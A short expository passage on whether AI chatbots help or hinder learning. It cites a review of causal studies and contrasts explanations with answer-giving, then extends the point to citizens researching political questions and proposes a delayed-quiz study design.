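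Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that a Stanford review published in November 2026 found only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students in those 52 studies generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the task for them, though neither use helped consistently. This fits the results from Turkey, where the same model did harm when students could ask it for answers but no measurable harm when it gave them hints.

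Schoolwork is an imperfect guide to public affairs because citizens who forget what a new law does can ask a chatbot again, whereas students have to solve the next equation alone. But looking things up is less useful for noticing errors. Someone who knows roughly how many immigrants arrive each year may doubt a wildly exaggerated figure in a speech, while someone who has always relied on a chatbot for such figures may see no reason to check it.

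People who use a chatbot to research a political question also resemble the students who received explanations more than those who copied answers. Luettgau and colleagues found that such people learn from the chatbot, but their before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much anyone would remember a month later. A study could test this by adapting Bastani's design. Some people would read news articles, others would read AI summaries of the same articles, and all would take a quiz without help several weeks later.
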